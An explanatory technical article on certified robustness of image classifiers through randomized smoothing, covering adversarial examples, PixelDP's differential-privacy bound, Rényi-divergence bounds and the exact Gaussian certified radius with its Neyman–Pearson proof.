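# Certified adversarial robustness from Gaussian and Laplace noise, and its cost in clean accuracy

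## Adversarial perturbations, certificates and classification by noisy vote

Randomized smoothing is a method for defending image classifiers against deliberate tampering with images. Instead of processing an image once, as an ordinary classifier does, a smoothed classifier processes hundreds or thousands of copies, each with its own random noise, and returns the most common answer. When that answer wins the vote by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter it. The method's main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images.

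Most measurements of that loss of clean accuracy use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs (50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing) in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet is the harder benchmark. Its competition version has larger photographs, with about 1.2 million for training, in 1,000 classes.

### Small changes that alter the answer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a different answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the altered inputs adversarial examples. To find one, they took an image and a wrong label and used optimization to search for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. They succeeded for every network and every image they tried, and the changes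 were hard to see.

Adversarial perturbations cause errors because of how they are chosen. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues altered pixels by about 0.065 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a small network misclassified every altered image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why tiny perturbations can have a large effect. Many small changes add up when a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. If each pixel changes by a tiny amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum rises by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel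 changes by more than ε. Random changes mostly cancel because they raise the sum about as often as they lower it. The weakness has persisted beyond the networks of that period, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports it for most convolutional networks, the type long standard for images.

### Three measures of size

"Small" needs a definition before anyone can prove anything about it. Write the perturbation as δ, a list of changes δ₁, …, δₙ, one for each number in the image. Three measures, called norms, are in common use:

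- ℓ1 norm: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|, the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the Euclidean length.
- ℓ∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest single change.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 size of 0.5 buys an attacker any of the following changes, among many others:

| Change to the image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
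|---|---|---|---|
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 values by 0.05 each | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| All 3,072 values by about 0.009 each | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.009 |

The change in the top row shifts one colour value of one pixel by half its range. The change in the bottom row shifts every value by a little over 2 on the 0–255 scale used in image files, which is too faint to notice.

A limit in one norm translates poorly into another. Experiments with ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 often allow every pixel value to change by up to 8/255, about 0.031. Such a change can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so a guarantee up to ℓ2 size 0.5 does not cover all such changes. Some harmless-looking changes are large in all three norms. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves the object easy to recognize but changes many pixel values, often by a lot.

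### Defences that have survived, and defences with a proof

An empirical defence is one that has withstood the attacks people have tried on it. The best known is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST against a fast attack they had devised, the network's error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Such a result applies only to the attack tested, and somebody may later find a better one.

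Stronger attacks have usually broken uncertified defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine such defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Strong attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels most increases the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the errors. The paper approximated or recovered the missing gradient, defeating six of the seven completely and one partially. Four of the seven, when used alone, had 0% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of 0.031.

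Attacks kept breaking new defences even after testing improved. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that a later evaluation broke all thirteen defences it examined, which were published between 2018 and 2020. Athalye and colleagues explain this record by noting that an attacker needs only one successful attack, whereas a defender has to show that none exists. Testing can't show this, because even a tiny image has far too many possible perturbations to try.

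A certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer at one input stays the same for every perturbation up to a stated size. For a classifier g, an input x and a radius R, it establishes that

g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R.

A certificate covers every perturbation within the stated limit, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet. It applies to one image and one norm, and it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so the prediction may still be wrong. Most certification methods are also conservative, so when they fail to certify an image, an adversarial perturbation may or may not exist.

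Early certificates came from analysing a network's internal computations directly, which becomes unmanageable as networks grow. Smoothing avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that exact methods had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks, and that smoothing was the only certified defence that had proved feasible on full-resolution ImageNet. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still describes randomized smoothing and its variants as the state of the art in worst-case guarantees, but notes that real systems adopt such resource-intensive defences only selectively. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* argues that the certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations people cannot see.

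### The noisy vote

The construction starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier f. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the random noise added to each pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever class f is most likely to output on a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is random noise at level σ.

The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability of the winning class. Suppose f labels 870 of 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph "horse", 100 "deer" and the rest something else. Then g returns "horse", and p_A is around 0.87. This figure is an estimate because nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network. *Position* (2025) describes the procedure used in practice, which averages the base classifier's outputs over a finite number of noisy copies and puts confidence bounds around the result.

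The vote resists tampering because the noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of x + δ come from overlapping distributions. If δ is short compared with σ, an image that could have come from one distribution could nearly as easily have come from the other. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1, no class can gain or lose more than 8 percentage points of the vote, whichever network is used. If the true share of "horse" was 87%, it is still at least 79% after the attack, so the classifier still answers "horse". The certified radius R is the perturbation size up to which this argument guarantees the same answer.

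A classifier that labels every image "horse" is perfectly robust but right on only a tenth of CIFAR-10, so researchers report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier gets right. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share for which its answer is both correct and provably stable, with a certified radius of at least r. It cannot increase as r grows.

### Gaussian noise, Laplace noise and the function Φ

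Two kinds of noise dominate the subject. Each adds an independent random number z, with mean zero, to every value in the image. The probability densities are

Gaussian: (1/√(2πσ²)) · exp(−z²/2σ²)

Laplace: (1/2b) · exp(−|z|/b), with standard deviation σ = b√2.

The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. About 1.4% of its draws land more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.3% for the Gaussian.

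More importantly, when the densities for all the pixel values are multiplied together, the Gaussian product depends only on the noise's ℓ2 norm, while the Laplace product depends only on its ℓ1 norm. The first guarantees matched these norms. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) proved protection against ℓ2 perturbations with Gaussian noise and against ℓ1 perturbations with Laplace noise.

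Calculations with Gaussian noise use the normal distribution function Φ, where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2.33) ≈ 0.99. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a distance, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. It is zero at one half and rises without limit as the probability approaches 1, which is why a near-unanimous vote can support a large certified radius.

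*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses Φ to explain how a classifier can handle heavy noise and still be fooled by a tiny perturbation. Suppose a linear classifier, whose classes meet at a flat boundary, errs on 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1. A typical noisy copy lies σ√3072 ≈ 5.54 from the original, while the boundary lies at σΦ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 0.23, more than twenty times closer. An attacker can cross the boundary with a much smaller perturbation because it points straight at the boundary, which random noise seldom does. Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but most of the distances Ford and colleagues measured for several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the linear prediction.

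This connection gives smoothing its opening. Error rates under random noise are easy to measure, and they carry information about the nearest dangerous perturbation.

### Noise in training and noise at prediction

Noise can enter at two stages, and discussions of "training with noise for robustness" often run them together.

A developer can add noise only to the training images and then use the finished network in the ordinary way, with one prediction per image, but this gives no guarantee of robustness. Whether it helps seems to depend on the attack. In a control experiment on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of random noise and measured error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on adversarial examples, close to the 89.4% of an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues saw moderate gains from Gaussian noise. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss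 in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, found that networks trained on noise but used without a vote could match smoothed ones under attack, especially at low noise levels. The size of the attacks probably explains much of the disagreement, since Goodfellow and colleagues let theirs change every pixel by a quarter of its full range. All of these results are empirical, and a stronger attack could make any of them worse.

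The guarantee comes from the noise added at prediction, through a vote over noisy copies of the input and a theorem about the vote's margin. The theorem holds however the base classifier was trained. Randomized defences without such a theorem have a poor record. Athalye and colleagues broke several that randomized the input or the network, and they overcame the randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) likewise warns that noise-injecting defences often appear strong because they obscure gradients, and that the usual checks can miss this.

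**Noise-augmented training before a noisy vote.** Training the base classifier on noisy images makes the certificate useful, although the proof does not require it. At moderately high σ, noisy photographs look so unlike clean ones that a network trained only on clean images classifies them badly. The smoothed classifier is then either wrong or too evenly split to certify much. Gao and colleagues compared base classifiers trained with and without noise on four image datasets, and accuracy after smoothing collapsed at a lower noise level for those trained without it. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) calls noisy training crucial to any non-trivial performance.

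More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the image, and even a well-trained base classifier cannot use detail that the noise has wiped out. When Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.12 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 83% to 47%.

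## The first guarantee: robustness from differential privacy

Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first proof that a noisy vote resists tampering. They noticed that differential privacy, a condition designed to protect people's records in a database, also limits what an attacker can achieve by altering an image, and they used it to build a defence called PixelDP. Later bounds certify much larger perturbations from the same noise, but the PixelDP proof is short, covers both Gaussian and Laplace noise, and requires no assumptions about the layers after the noise.

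### From database rows to pixels

Differential privacy is a condition on randomized computations over databases. A hospital that publishes the average age of its patients might add random noise to the figure, so that nobody can work out from it whether a particular person is in the records. The formal condition compares two databases d and d′ that differ slightly, traditionally in a single row. A randomized computation A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

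P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

Here ε and δ are privacy parameters, z is the noise, and u is the perturbation. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, an output that has a 10% chance on one database has at most a 32% chance on its neighbour. The condition applies in both directions because either database can be d.

PixelDP treats an image as the database and its pixel values as the rows. Two images count as neighbours if they differ by at most L in a chosen norm, where L is the size of attack the defender wants to withstand. If the outputs for neighbouring images x and x + u have similar distributions, an attacker gains little by replacing one with the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, calls this use of privacy "conceptual rather than sociological". PixelDP keeps nobody's data secret, including the training images,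 which differential privacy is usually used to protect in machine learning.

### The proof

For each class k, the network in PixelDP outputs a score A_k(x) between 0 and 1, which is random because of the noise. PixelDP returns the class with the highest expected score E(A_k(x)). Voting is the special case in which the network's chosen class gets a score of 1 and every other class gets 0. Each expected score is then the probability that the network chooses that class, and the largest is p_A.

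Differential privacy limits changes in probabilities, so the proof first needs a limit on changes in expected scores. This is the expected-output stability lemma. If A takes values between 0 and b and satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for changes up to size L, then for every u with ‖u‖ ≤ L,

E(A(x)) ≤ e^ε · E(A(x + u)) + bδ.

To prove it, use the fact that the mean of a quantity between 0 and b equals the area under the curve P(A > t):

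E(A(x)) = ∫₀ᵇ P(A(x) > t) dt

≤ ∫₀ᵇ [e^ε · P(A(x + u) > t) + δ] dt

= e^ε · E(A(x + u)) + bδ.

The second line applies the privacy condition, for each t, to the set of outputs above t. Class scores never exceed 1, so b = 1 from here on.

The robustness condition follows from two uses of the lemma. Let m be the largest expected score at x among the classes other than k, and suppose that

E(A_k(x)) > e^(2ε) · m + (1 + e^ε)δ.

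Then k still has the highest expected score at x + u, for every u of size up to L. Applying the lemma to class k and rearranging gives a floor for its score after the attack:

E(A_k(x + u)) ≥ (E(A_k(x)) − δ) / e^ε.

By the assumed condition, this floor is strictly higher than

(e^(2ε) · m + (1 + e^ε)δ − δ) / e^ε = e^ε · m + δ.

Now apply the lemma to any rival class i, with x and x + u exchanged:

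E(A_i(x + u)) ≤ e^ε · E(A_i(x)) + δ ≤ e^ε · m + δ.

The score of class k therefore stays above e^ε · m + δ, which no rival's score can exceed, so the answer does not change.

The factor e^(2ε) appears because an attack can shrink the winner's score by a factor of e^ε and raise a rival's by the same factor. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the values Lecuyer and colleagues used in their experiments, the top score must exceed 7.39 times the runner-up's score plus 0.19. In a two-class vote, the winner therefore needs just over 90% of the votes.

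The certificate is certain to hold if the expected scores are known exactly, even though people often describe δ as the probability that privacy fails. Since no score exceeds 1, a complete failure on a δ-sized share of outcomes changes an expected score by at most δ, and the condition already allows for that. The certificate can be wrong only because a program has to estimate the expected scores from a finite number of noisy copies.

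### How much noise, and where to put it

A designer can add noise to the image itself or to the numbers that the network's first layers compute from it. In the second case, the amount of noise depends on how strongly those layers, written h, amplify a change in the image. Their sensitivity is

Δ = the maximum of ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of different images.

The norm in the denominator is the attacker's. The norm in the numerator is ℓ1 for Laplace noise and ℓ2 for Gaussian noise. If the noise goes straight into the pixels, h changes nothing, and Δ = 1 when the two norms match. The required noise levels are

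Laplace: σ = √2 · ΔL/ε, which gives (ε, 0)-differential privacy;

Gaussian: σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · ΔL/ε, which gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for ε ≤ 1.

The Laplace formula can be checked directly for noise on the pixels. The density of the noise is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/b), where b is now the scale of the Laplace distribution. Moving the centre by u changes the ℓ1 distance to any point by at most ‖u‖₁, so the density there changes by a factor of at most exp(‖u‖₁/b). Setting b = L/ε keeps this factor within e^ε, and the standard deviation is b√2. Gaussian noise has no such limit because the ratio between two shifted Gaussian densities grows without bound far out in the direction of u. Points that far out are rare, and the δ term accounts for them.

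With ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 1, the Gaussian formula gives σ ≈ 2.54L, so withstanding an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 takes noise with a standard deviation of about 0.25. For a fixed σ, doubling the attack size doubles ε. A network built for one value of L can therefore certify other sizes, and PixelDP computes the largest size at which the robustness condition still holds for each image.

Any computation F that uses only the output of a differentially private step satisfies the same guarantee, a property called post-processing. This holds because F's output is in a set S exactly when its input is in the set of values that F maps into S, and the definition of differential privacy already covers that set. The designer therefore needs to know the sensitivity only of the layers before the noise. There can be any number of later layers, of any complexity, provided that no connection bypasses the noise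 layer.

Adding noise early in the network is attractive because sensitivity is easier to bound there. The first layer of an image network is usually a convolution, which is a linear map, and for ℓ2 attacks its sensitivity is the largest singular value of its matrix. Deeper in the network, the simplest bound multiplies the sensitivities of successive layers and becomes looser with each one. Training can also enlarge the weights before the noise layer, which makes the signal stronger relative to the noise but breaks the assumption about Δ. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore rescaled or projected those weights during training to keep Δ at or below 1.

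Post-processing also allows the defence to sit in front of an already trained classifier. Lecuyer and colleagues trained an auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, with a noise layer inside it. They placed it before Inception-v3, an existing ImageNet network, then fine-tuned Inception for 20,000 steps while holding the auto-encoder fixed. This way, they did not have to train a large ImageNet classifier from scratch.

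### What PixelDP cost and what it certified

For each of five image datasets, Lecuyer and colleagues compared an ordinary network with versions built to withstand ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. On CIFAR-10 they used a wide residual network, a deep design with shortcut connections between layers, and added Gaussian noise after the first convolution. The other datasets were ImageNet, MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). Clean accuracy came out as follows:

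| Attack size built for | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| L = 0.03 | 93.3% | 73.4% | – | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| L = 0.1 | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| L = 0.3 | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% | 79.6% | 98.2% |
| L = 1.0 | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% | 28.2% | 11% |

(The paper's running text gives 37.7% for CIFAR-10 at L = 1.0, but that is the ImageNet figure.)

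Protection against attacks of size 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 16.2 on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets have images of the same size. Telling 100 classes apart presumably depends more on detail that noise hides. On MNIST, accuracy stayed high up to L = 0.3 but fell to roughly the level of guessing at L = 1.0.

PixelDP certified about 60% accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations up to 0.1 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That was new for networks and images of this size, but the perturbations are tiny. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale. On ImageNet, the network built for L = 0.1 had 59% certified accuracy at radius 0.09, and the one built for L = 0.3 had 40% at radius 0.2.

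The best choice of noise level σ depended on the size of the attacks to be defended against. On CIFAR-10, the network built for L = 0.03 had the highest certified accuracy at radii up to 0.03, the L = 0.1 network from 0.03 to about 0.14, and the L = 0.3 network beyond that.

Lecuyer and colleagues compared Laplace and Gaussian noise against ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10. At L = 0.1, clean accuracy was 90.5% with Laplace noise and 88.9% with Gaussian noise, and certified accuracy at radius 0.19 was 73% and 65.4%, respectively. At L = 0.3, certified accuracy was about 1.5 points higher with Gaussian noise. These results depend on the bounds as well as the noise, so they don't show which distribution is better.

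The networks were much more accurate under actual attacks than their certificates guaranteed. The test used a strong optimization attack that averaged gradients over 20 noise draws per step, so that randomness alone would not defeat it. Against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5 on ImageNet, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 11%, while the L = 0.1 network's stayed above 60%. On CIFAR-10, the L = 0.1 network roughly matched the strongest adversarially trained network then available, both in clean accuracy (87.0% against 87.3%) and under ℓ2 attacks of size up to about 1.2. It did worse against ℓ∞ attacks, which the other network had been trained to resist. At size 0.01, its accuracy was 69%, eight points below the other network's.

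The certificates are more useful to people who can set doubtful cases aside. On CIFAR-10, more than 60% of predictions had a certified radius above 0.05, and 93.9% of those were correct. Certifying an image typically took 300 noisy copies and 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single pass, though 25 copies were usually enough to find the top class.

### Why the bound is loose

A defence may survive attacks of size 0.5 on most images but have a certified radius of only about 0.1. The arithmetic shows that the certificate is weak, though the attacks may also have missed some adversarial examples.

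Take a two-class vote with p_A = 0.9 and Gaussian noise on the pixels. The robustness condition becomes

0.9 > 0.1 · e^(2ε) + (1 + e^ε)δ.

At ε = 0.94, the first term on the right is 0.655, which leaves room for δ up to about 0.069. Solving the Gaussian noise formula for L then gives

L = σε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) = 0.94σ / 2.41 ≈ 0.39σ.

No other ε gives a larger radius. The exact certified radius, covered in the next section, is 1.28σ, so the radius from the privacy argument is less than a third as large.

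Much of the loss comes from the noise formula, which is sufficient for differential privacy but demands more noise than necessary. The exact value of δ for Gaussian noise and a shift of length rσ is

δ = Φ(r/2 − ε/r) − e^ε · Φ(−r/2 − ε/r),

a formula that Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give in slightly more general form. Putting in ε = 0.94 and δ = 0.069 and solving for r yields about 0.79. The same privacy guarantee, with the same parameters, thus holds for perturbations twice as long as the standard formula allows.

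The requirement that ε be at most 1 further weakens the PixelDP bound, which cannot exceed 0.57σ even if every noisy copy receives the same label. The exact radius, by contrast, grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity.

The simple argument from the overlap of the two clouds of noisy images certifies a larger radius here. A perturbation of length rσ can change any class's share of the vote by at most 2Φ(r/2) − 1. The winner of a 90–10 vote stays the same as long as each class's share changes by less than 40 points, which holds up to r ≈ 1.05, more than twice the PixelDP figure. But this argument also cannot certify a radius above 1.35σ, so a better bound is needed when the vote is close to unanimous.

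### A stronger bound from Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, kept the noisy vote and replaced the measure of similarity. Rényi divergence compares two distributions P and Q by averaging a power of the ratio between their densities:

D_λ(P‖Q) = (1/(λ − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^λ], for λ > 1.

The measure is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Its order, λ, determines how heavily large ratios count. Because the measure averages the ratio over the whole distribution, it needs neither a uniform limit on the ratio nor a separate allowance for exceptions.

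With Gaussian noise, a perturbation of length L produces a divergence of exactly λL²/2σ² between noisy copies of the original image and noisy copies of the altered one. Running both sets through the base classifier cannot increase this divergence, and the proof uses this fact where the PixelDP proof uses post-processing. The divergence between the class probabilities before and after the attack is therefore at most λL²/2σ².

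Li and colleagues then calculated the smallest divergence that can cost the top class its lead. The cheapest way is to bring the two leading classes level and rescale the rest. If p_B is the runner-up's probability, this takes a divergence of

−ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = ((p_A^(1−λ) + p_B^(1−λ))/2)^(1/(1−λ)).

If the attack produces less divergence than this, the answer cannot change. Solving for the length gives

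L = σ · √(−(2/λ) · ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M)),

and the defender may pick whichever λ makes L largest.

For the 90–10 vote, the best order is about 1.5. Then M = ((0.9^(−0.5) + 0.1^(−0.5))/2)^(−2) = 0.225, so tying the vote requires a divergence of −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80. The certified radius is σ√(2 × 0.80/1.5) ≈ 1.03σ, which is more than 2.5 times the PixelDP radius and about four-fifths of the exact radius.

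At this vote share the Rényi bound falls just short of the overlap argument, but it keeps growing as the vote becomes more lopsided:

| Two-class bound, Gaussian noise | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy (PixelDP) | 0.39σ | 0.55σ |
| Overlap of the two noise clouds | 1.05σ | 1.32σ |
| Rényi divergence | 1.03σ | 1.91σ |

None of these improvements requires a different network or more noise. A tighter proof certifies a larger radius from the same votes, or the same radius at a lower noise level, which reduces clean accuracy less. A loose bound makes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy look worse than it is, which explains part of the steep decline in the PixelDP results.

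Li and colleagues combined the better bound with a better training method, which penalized the network for treating a noisy copy differently from the original. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 100/255 ≈ 0.39, they reached 80.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 size of 36, evidently on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.14. The best competing certified method in their comparison, which bounded the network's internal computations, reached 68.8% and 58.7%. Their certified accuracy was still noticeably lower than their accuracy under real attacks, and they left open whether the bound was too low or the attacks too weak. With Laplace noise, the same reasoning gives an ℓ1 bound that is exact for two classes.

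### What became of the link with privacy

Cohen and colleagues proved the exact Gaussian radius in 2019 without using differential privacy, so they called the method "randomized smoothing" instead of PixelDP. For some years, the privacy argument seemed to be a first attempt that better mathematics had replaced.

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Lecuyer, showed that the slack came from using a single pair (ε, δ), not from privacy itself. The paper used a newer definition, f-differential privacy, which considers somebody who sees one output and has to guess which of two inputs produced it. The definition records a curve that gives, for each rate of one kind of mistake, the lowest possible rate of the other. A single pair (ε, δ) captures only part of that curve. With the full curve for Gaussian noise, the paper's version of the PixelDP argument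 gives exactly Cohen and colleagues' radius. Rose and Oprea describe another way to get the same optimal radius, using a family of divergences that amounts to knowing the right δ for every ε.

The privacy route has a practical advantage when a defence looks at the image more than once. Differential privacy comes with rules for composition, that is, for adding up the effect of several noisy steps even when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Lyu and colleagues proved that steps with Gaussian noise levels σ₁, …, σₙ carry the same guarantee as one step whose noise level σ satisfies

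1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₙ².

Two looks at σ = 0.5 each therefore certify as much as one look at about σ = 0.35. The first look can locate the object and the second can concentrate on it, and adapting the second look to the first does not reduce the radius. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies composition to a model that removes noise from an image over many steps. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends the approach to attackers who tamper with the training data as well as the test image, so that one certificate covers the noise added during training and at prediction.

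## The certified radius of Gaussian noise

Cohen and colleagues proved the exact radius for Gaussian noise, which is the largest ℓ2 radius that follows from the vote shares alone. From here on, δ again stands for the perturbation and ε for the noise.

### The theorem

Let c_A be the class that the base classifier f returns most often on noisy copies of x, with probability p_A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then g(x + δ) = c_A for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

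R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The theorem holds for any f, even a random one. It still holds when a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B, so it can be used with sampled votes.

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula shrinks to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The short formula is also safe with more than two classes, because the runner-up cannot have more than 1 − p_A of the votes, but it may give a smaller radius. For the photograph with 87% of its votes for "horse" and 10% for "deer", σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.60 by the full formula and 0.56 by the short one. The gap is wider when the other votes are split among several classes. If the top class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18, while the short formula gives no certificate because the top class has less than half the votes. Cohen and colleagues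 used the short formula anyway, because they found that the votes missing from the top class tend to go to a single other class.

With σ = 0.5, the short formula gives these radii:

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

The radius grows slowly once the vote is nearly unanimous. Cutting the dissenting votes from 10% to 1% adds 0.52 to the radius, and cutting them from 1% to 0.1% adds another 0.38.

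The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. An attack of length 0.5 changes each pixel less on a large photograph than on a small one, but Cohen and colleagues argued that large images also tolerate more noise, which allows a larger radius. If a smoothed classifier works on small images at noise level σ, it can be adapted to images of twice the width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels and passing the result to the same base classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so noise at level 2σ on the large image becomes noise at level σ on the small one. The votes stay the same and the radius doubles. An attack that changes every pixel by a fixed amount also doubles in length, because it covers four times as many pixels, so the protection per pixel is unchanged.

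### Proof by the worst possible classifier

For a fixed perturbation δ, let X and Y be random noisy copies of the original and altered images, drawn from Gaussians of the same shape centred at x and x + δ respectively. The vote establishes only that f labels X as the top class, c_A, with probability at least p_A. Many classifiers meet this condition. If c_A keeps its lead at x + δ under all of them, it keeps its lead under the actual network, so the proof considers the classifier least likely to label Y as c_A.

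Each noisy image z has density μ_X(z) under X and μ_Y(z) under Y. That classifier must assign the label c_A to a set of images with total probability p_A under X and as little probability as possible under Y. The natural way to build this set is to add images in increasing order of the ratio μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) until the set's probability under X reaches p_A.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, confirms that no other plan does better. Let S be the set of images whose ratio is at most t, with t chosen so that S has probability p_A under X. Let h(z) be the probability that some competing classifier labels z as c_A, and suppose that this classifier also meets the quota. Under Y, its share of c_A votes minus the share of S is

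∫ h·μ_Y over the images outside S − ∫ (1 − h)·μ_Y over the images in S,

since everything the two have in common cancels. Outside S, μ_Y is greater than t·μ_X, and inside S it is at most t·μ_X. The difference is therefore at least

t · [∫ h·μ_X outside S − ∫ (1 − h)·μ_X in S].

The bracket is the competitor's share under X minus S's share under X. It is not negative because the competitor meets the quota, so the competitor's share under Y is at least S's.

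For Gaussian noise, the ratio is

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ² ).

The ratio depends on z only through the product δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The images with a small ratio therefore form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

The rest is one-dimensional. Along any single direction, the noise is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so a half-space with probability p_A under X has its boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary by ‖δ‖. After the attack, the top class therefore has at least

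Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the votes. The same reasoning with the inequalities reversed shows that no rival can have more than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Since Φ is increasing, the top class stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ exceeds Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and the attack has length 0.3, the Neyman–Pearson argument guarantees that the top class keeps at least Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or 75%, of the votes. The overlap argument guarantees only 66%, because it subtracts the largest possible loss, 24 points, whatever the class's starting share. Only a half-space whose boundary runs midway between x and x + δ can lose that much, and it starts with 62% of the votes rather than 90%.

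The Neyman-Pearson lemma was originally a way to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample. The worst base classifier is such a test, applied to noisy versions of the original and altered images, which is why f-differential privacy leads to the same radius. The proof is short because the ratio of the densities of two shifted Gaussians has a simple form. When the randomization also includes random subsampling of the training data, Rose and Oprea found the ratio too complicated for this proof and used divergences instead.

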